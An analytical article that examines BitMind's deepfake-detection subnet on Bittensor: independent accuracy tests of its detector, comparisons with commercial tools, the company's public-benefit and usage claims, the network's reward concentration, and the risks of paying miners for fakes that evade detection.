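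Even if newer versions are better, the competition may not be the reason. BitMind added new training data between versions and may also have changed the detector's design. It also did its own training each time. Miyachi and Uys say this in-house work stayed roughly constant, so they credit the gains to what the competition supplied. They did not retrain one design with and without the latest data, and they leave that experiment to future work.

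That experiment would show the value of fresh data, but not whether a competition is the best way to get it. BitMind could also collect fakes from new generators itself and train on those. GenConViT's result suggests this can work well, because retraining on relevant examples, without token rewards, raised its AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos from 0.63 to 0.82. A fair test of the competition would give both approaches the same budget and compare the detectors they produced.

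In a separate experiment on about 97,000 images, the full four-branch image detector had an AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.922 for the best single branch, which came from a winning entry. Combining the branches helped more in the worst cases. Every branch did badly on at least one of 31 groups of fakes, while the full detector never fell below 0.851. But the experiment cannot separate the miners' contribution from BitMind's, because Miyachi and Uys did not test the three miner-derived branches together without BitMind's addition, or the winning entry as the miner had submitted it.

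### What outsiders can check

Miyachi and Uys list several limits of their tests. They tested one dated version, did not test audio, and left out some benchmarks for licensing or access reasons, including Chameleon, a difficult set of images that had fooled people. Two of their three detectors process the whole frame, while many rival methods first crop to the face, which may put BMF at a disadvantage on face swaps. The public datasets also contain mostly faces and photographs, while BitMind's customers send a wider mix, so they warn against treating the results as an estimate of accuracy in everyday use.

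A detector may also do well on a test because it saw the same media in training. BitMind searched several datasets for near-copies of BMF's training media and removed matches from the face-video tests. Putting the matches back changed the AUC by at most 0.017. BitMind does not list Deepfake-Eval-2024 among the datasets it checked, although that dataset's media had circulated on public networks that a web-scraped training collection might cover.

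BitMind has released the gasbench software and the competition code, but not BMF's weights or its score for each test item. While the API serves the April version, outsiders can check the results by sending it a public dataset. All but the smallest tests would cost money, because the free allowance is 100 scans a month and the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images alone would take 20 months at that rate. Once BitMind updates the API, the same check would test a newer detector. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison of successive versions unless BitMind gives them access to the older ones.

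## Independent testing and the claim of public benefit

Before Miyachi and Uys published their evaluation, researchers in Dublin had tested BitMind's free web detector. The detector did much worse than BitMind's advertising suggests. The result also matters for Bittensor, because its supporters present Subnet 34 as an example of the network paying for something the public needs.

### The Dublin test

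*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared six tools that an investigator or journalist can use for free. Three are forensic platforms, which display traces such as uneven compression and leave the user to interpret them. The other three, DecopyAI, FaceOnLive and BitMind, return a verdict of real or fake with a confidence score.

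The researchers gave these three classifiers 150 images, of which 110 showed faces and 40 showed crime scenes. An investigator with law-enforcement experience had first judged the same images without knowing the answers, using nothing but zoom. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| | Accuracy | Fakes caught, of 90 | Real images recognised, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 94% | 85 (94%) | 56 (93%) |
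| FaceOnLive | 79% | 63 (70%) | 55 (92%) |
| BitMind | 68% | 47 (52%) | 55 (92%) |
| DecopyAI | 66% | 43 (48%) | 56 (93%) |

BitMind rarely labeled a real image as fake, but it missed almost half the fakes. It detected 14 of 20 faces made by diffusion models and 7 of 10 face swaps, but only 4 of 10 images from each of two older generators, StyleGAN3 and StarGAN2. It missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars, as did the other two classifiers. Excluding HeyGen would raise BitMind's recall only to 59%.

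The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for BitMind's recall is wide, from about 42% to 62%. BitMind and DecopyAI differ by only three correct answers, which makes them effectively tied. The groups of ten are even weaker evidence, since a detector that catches a quarter of all HeyGen images would miss ten in a row about 6% of the time.

The human result comes from one person. In March 2026, Rettinger and colleagues wrote that "human evaluators" substantially outperformed the tools. Their later abstract for DFRWS APAC 2026, a digital forensics conference, more cautiously describes one blinded investigator with a higher "point estimate". Other work makes the human lead more believable. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 AI detectors on two sets of videos, and the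 people did better on both.

BitMind could still be useful as a second opinion. When its answer matched the investigator's, that answer was right 97% of the time. Their answers differed on about 51 images, and the investigator was right on about 45 of those. Rettinger and colleagues recommend such tools for early sorting, but not as evidence on their own.

It is uncertain which BitMind system they tested. They posted the study on 2 March 2026, six weeks before BitMind froze the April version of BMF. Miyachi and Uys write that the study covered BMF, which would have to be an earlier version. But the results page showed the spread of confidence scores across all the models in use, which would also fit the older system that combined many miners' answers.

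The newer version may be better. Miyachi and Uys measured a balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on fakes and on real images) of 87% for the April BMF on DF40, a collection that Rettinger and colleagues also drew on. BitMind's balanced accuracy in Dublin was 72%, but the two tests used different mixes of images, so the gap does not measure how much BitMind improved.

Miyachi and Uys accept low recall as a fair criticism. In response, they published BMF's recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and they call the 24% on videos an open weakness. The Dublin researchers had found a slightly different problem. They used the detector's ordinary verdicts rather than a strict threshold, which commonly lowers recall, and it still missed nearly half the fakes and wrongly flagged 8% of the real images. Miyachi and Uys did not rerun the 150 images or explain the HeyGen misses.

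### How rival tools did

The Dublin study appears to be the only published outside test of BitMind's accuracy. A larger audit of commercial detectors did not include it. In September 2025, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, ran nine image tools and three video tools on political deepfakes and authentic media from social networks, 232 images and 173 videos in all. Most items were fake, so they compared the tools with a dummy that calls everything fake. These are the results for the three video tools and for the most accurate image tool:

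| | Images, accuracy | Images, AUC | Videos, accuracy | Videos, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 93.5% | 0.958 | – | – |
| Incode | 91.1% | 0.527 | 77.3% | 0.447 |
| AI or Not | 89.2% | 0.950 | 75.1% | 0.594 |
| Hive Moderation | 83.6% | 0.945 | 44.5% | 0.780 |
| Dummy | 86.2% | 0.5 | 81.5% | 0.5 |

Only four of the nine image tools were more accurate than the dummy, and none of the video tools were. Incode's AUC is close to guessing on images and worse than guessing on videos, despite its seemingly good accuracy. It also rejected items in which it found no usable face, so its figures cover fewer items.

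These results show that a commercial tool could do well on real-world images in 2025, and that other detectors besides BitMind struggle with video. They can't be used to rank BitMind against these companies, because nobody tested them on the same media.

Advertised accuracy is a poor guide to performance in this market. Lin and colleagues note that several vendors claim more than 98% accuracy, while four of the tools they tested scored below 65% on images. BitMind's *Security in an AI-Powered World* also gives a high figure, 97% accuracy on video, but in BitMind's own test BMF classified only 73.0% of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos correctly.

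### What the public gets

Much of the writing about BitMind's public value comes from The TAO Daily, a news site that covers and promotes Bittensor. One of its headline summaries calls BitMind one of the network's "most mission-critical subnets". The site's *How BitMind is Building a Decentralized Immune System Against Deepfakes* makes the fullest version of the argument, calling for truth to be treated "as a shared public good" and saying the competition ensures that "no single organization controls the truth pipeline". BitMind makes a similar pitch in *Press & Media*, which describes detection "evolving through open competition to restore trust in digital media".

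Supporters say that anyone can compete, the apps are free, the data are public and the detectors adapt faster than a closed company's would.

BitMind offers a free extension for Chrome and Edge, and MediaVillage's *Fake Photo?*, a promotional article, lists five free BitMind tools. How much these tools help depends on how reliable their answers are. If users checked 1,000 images, 100 of them fake, and the detector performed as it did in Dublin, it would flag 52 fakes and 75 real images, so most of its warnings would be wrong. It would also call the other 48 fakes real, so a "real" verdict would lower the chance that an image was fake only from 10% to about 5.5%.

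Public data may be the best-supported part of the case for BitMind's public benefit, because outside researchers have used its images. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes an entry in ImageCLEF 2026, a research contest. The organisers supplied no training set, and the standard benchmarks lacked images from FLUX, a newer family of generators, so the team built a test set of 10,000 images to choose between existing detectors. Half came from BitMind's public collections of SDXL and FLUX images.

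One detector had an AUC of 0.995 on BitMind's images but averaged only 0.562 on manipulated faces, so Kim and colleagues paired it with a detector that specialised in faces. They also included BitMind images in the set they used to choose a threshold. The pair caught 88% of the fakes made by contest teams but correctly classified only 43–57% of real images. Kim and colleagues attribute this weakness to the way they set the threshold, not to BitMind's data.

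However, this is evidence that BitMind's older data releases are useful, not that paying generative miners is. The images came from BitMind's Hugging Face account rather than from GAS-Station. Both generators have openly available versions, so Kim and colleagues could have made similar images themselves, though using BitMind's saved them work.

The claim of faster adaptation is harder to support. BMF did improve between November 2025 and April 2026, but BitMind has not shown that the competition caused the improvement. The Dublin results also point to a weakness on older generators. The detector missed six in ten images from StarGAN2 and StyleGAN3, which date from 2020 and 2021, so it was not failing because the fakes were too new. Adding the latest generators to a competition does little to improve detection of older ones unless the tests also keep enough of the older ones.

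### Users, customers and revenue

The TAO Daily's *BitMind Outlines Roadmap to Digital Trust in this New Era* reports more than 150,000 monthly active users and unspecified revenue from the API and premium tiers. On its home page in July 2026, BitMind claimed "millions of users" in more than 100 countries, under a heading about serving thousands daily. These figures could all be true if most people try the detector only once, but no outsider seems to have checked them.

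BitMind also advertises more than two million scans a week and at least ten enterprise deployments. Scans are a weak measure of use, because a browser extension can check many pictures that its user never wondered about. The company describes one business case, in which its software helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1 million, but it does not name the client. The text under the home page heading "Trusted by Leading Organizations" does not name the organizations either.

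Some other subnets have disclosed more. The Block reports that Reading Football Club uses a video product from the subnet Score, though it calls adoption of Bittensor "arguably slow-going". The TAO Daily's *Yanez (SN54) Lifts the Hood on Revenue, Buybacks, Big Clients* reports that BitMind's partner Yanez loses $35,000 to $40,000 a month and has bought back about $15,000 worth of tokens, equal to roughly 20% of the year's receivables. That implies receivables of only about $75,000, but investors can at least examine the figure.

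BitMind does not seem to have published comparable accounts or named a paying customer. Its default share of new tokens was worth roughly $3,500 a day at the 2026 price, before allowing for the effect of selling them. Without revenue figures, outsiders cannot tell whether payments from customers could fund the free services if the token income fell.

### Open entry and central control

Anyone who pays to register can compete on Subnet 34, and BitMind publishes the competition's code. That is more open than hiring a closed research team. But BitMind describes detector mining as "centrally governed in model and data handling". The company writes the scoring rules, runs the tests on the same computing stack as its business services, keeps the private holdout, trains the production model and answers customers' requests.

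Privacy is a good reason for BitMind to handle customers' files itself. Under its first design, it passed them to miners. BitMind says it now processes files in memory and does not retain them. It has also planned versions that customers could run on their own machines, so some may not have to send their files to BitMind.

BitMind could keep customers' photographs private without choosing the tests or withholding BMF's scores for individual items in public datasets. It has commercial reasons to keep the model's weights private, and releasing them would also make it easier to design fakes that evade the model. BitMind also promises miners "full model privacy", so the public gets neither the winning detectors nor the model built from them. If BitMind closed its service, outsiders would still have the data and the competition code but would have to train their own detector.

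BitMind has opened the search for detectors to outsiders but still controls the answer that a user sees, so it is wrong to say that no single organisation controls the pipeline. The blockchain does little to check this control, because validators follow BitMind's scoring rules.

### Does Bittensor reward good work?

There is also some doubt about whether Bittensor pays the people who do the best work. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed about 6.7 million daily records from all 64 active subnets, covering March 2023 to 12 February 2025. They work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI project, so they may have an interest in how Bittensor compares.

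They calculated how closely earnings tracked stake and performance within each subnet. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no such relationship:

| | Stake and earnings | Performance and earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor mainly rewards wealth. For validators that is partly by design, because the payment formula counts their stake. The correlation between miners' stake and earnings is more surprising, because the formula that Lui and Sun reproduce does not count a miner's own stake. The correlation does not show that stake caused the earnings, since successful miners may have left their earnings staked.

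"Performance" here is a trust score that reflects agreement among validators, so it does not measure whether a miner's detector can recognise a fake.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority. Validators with a majority of the stake can decide what miners earn, so this concentration is a more serious problem than the miners' correlations.

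Subnet 34 opened in August 2024, so it should be among the 64 subnets in the study. Lui and Sun chart results for each subnet but do not discuss Subnet 34. The rules have also changed a great deal since then. Bittensor began valuing subnets through their own tokens the day after the study's data end, and BitMind replaced its scoring six months later. Under winner-take-all payment, a detector's score should matter more than it did, although the money may be even more concentrated. According to the newsletter Own Your Mind, since 14 August 2026 an account has also needed 18% of a subnet's locked stake to attempt a takeover. The study does not show where Subnet 34's rewards go now, but it is a good reason to check.

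### Paying for fakes that work

Subnet 34 pays generative miners more when their fakes fool detectors. BitMind treats realism as a goal, saying in its post on GAS that these miners "push the frontier of synthetic realism". This raises the worry that BitMind is paying people to get better at deception.

BitMind argues that publishing the results lets everyone learn from them. The post describes the fakes as "open, renewable training data for the broader field" and says that a shared collection puts miners on an equal footing. Miyachi and Uys add that outsiders can use GAS-Station to train and test their own detectors. Neither the post nor their paper discusses misuse.

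Publishing finished fakes probably helps defenders more than deceivers. Developers can train detectors on a fake without knowing how it was made. Fraudsters usually need a particular person's face or voice, so a stranger's video is of little use to them. Validators write the prompts, so miners do not choose the subject. Most of the underlying generators are also available to anyone outside Subnet 34. Like BitMind, ImageCLEF 2026 scored teams on how well their fakes evaded detectors.

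Publishing each batch before updating the detector still carries some risk. BMF missed 7.7% of the images and 20% of the videos that miners added in late June and early July 2026, so the public collection held about 1,200 images and 3,400 videos that BitMind's live detector would have classified as real. Anyone could find these files by running the collection through the API, and then see which prompts and generators had produced them. BitMind could reduce this risk by updating the detector first.

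A bigger concern is that some of the images in GAS-Station come from miners who did not disclose how they made them. Such a miner can earn tokens while perfecting a way to evade detectors, then use it elsewhere or sell it, while defenders see only the images. C2PA checks do not rule this out, because some of the released images may lack C2PA records. There is no public evidence that a miner has done this. BitMind could make it harder by paying the bonus only to miners who confidentially disclose their methods to it.
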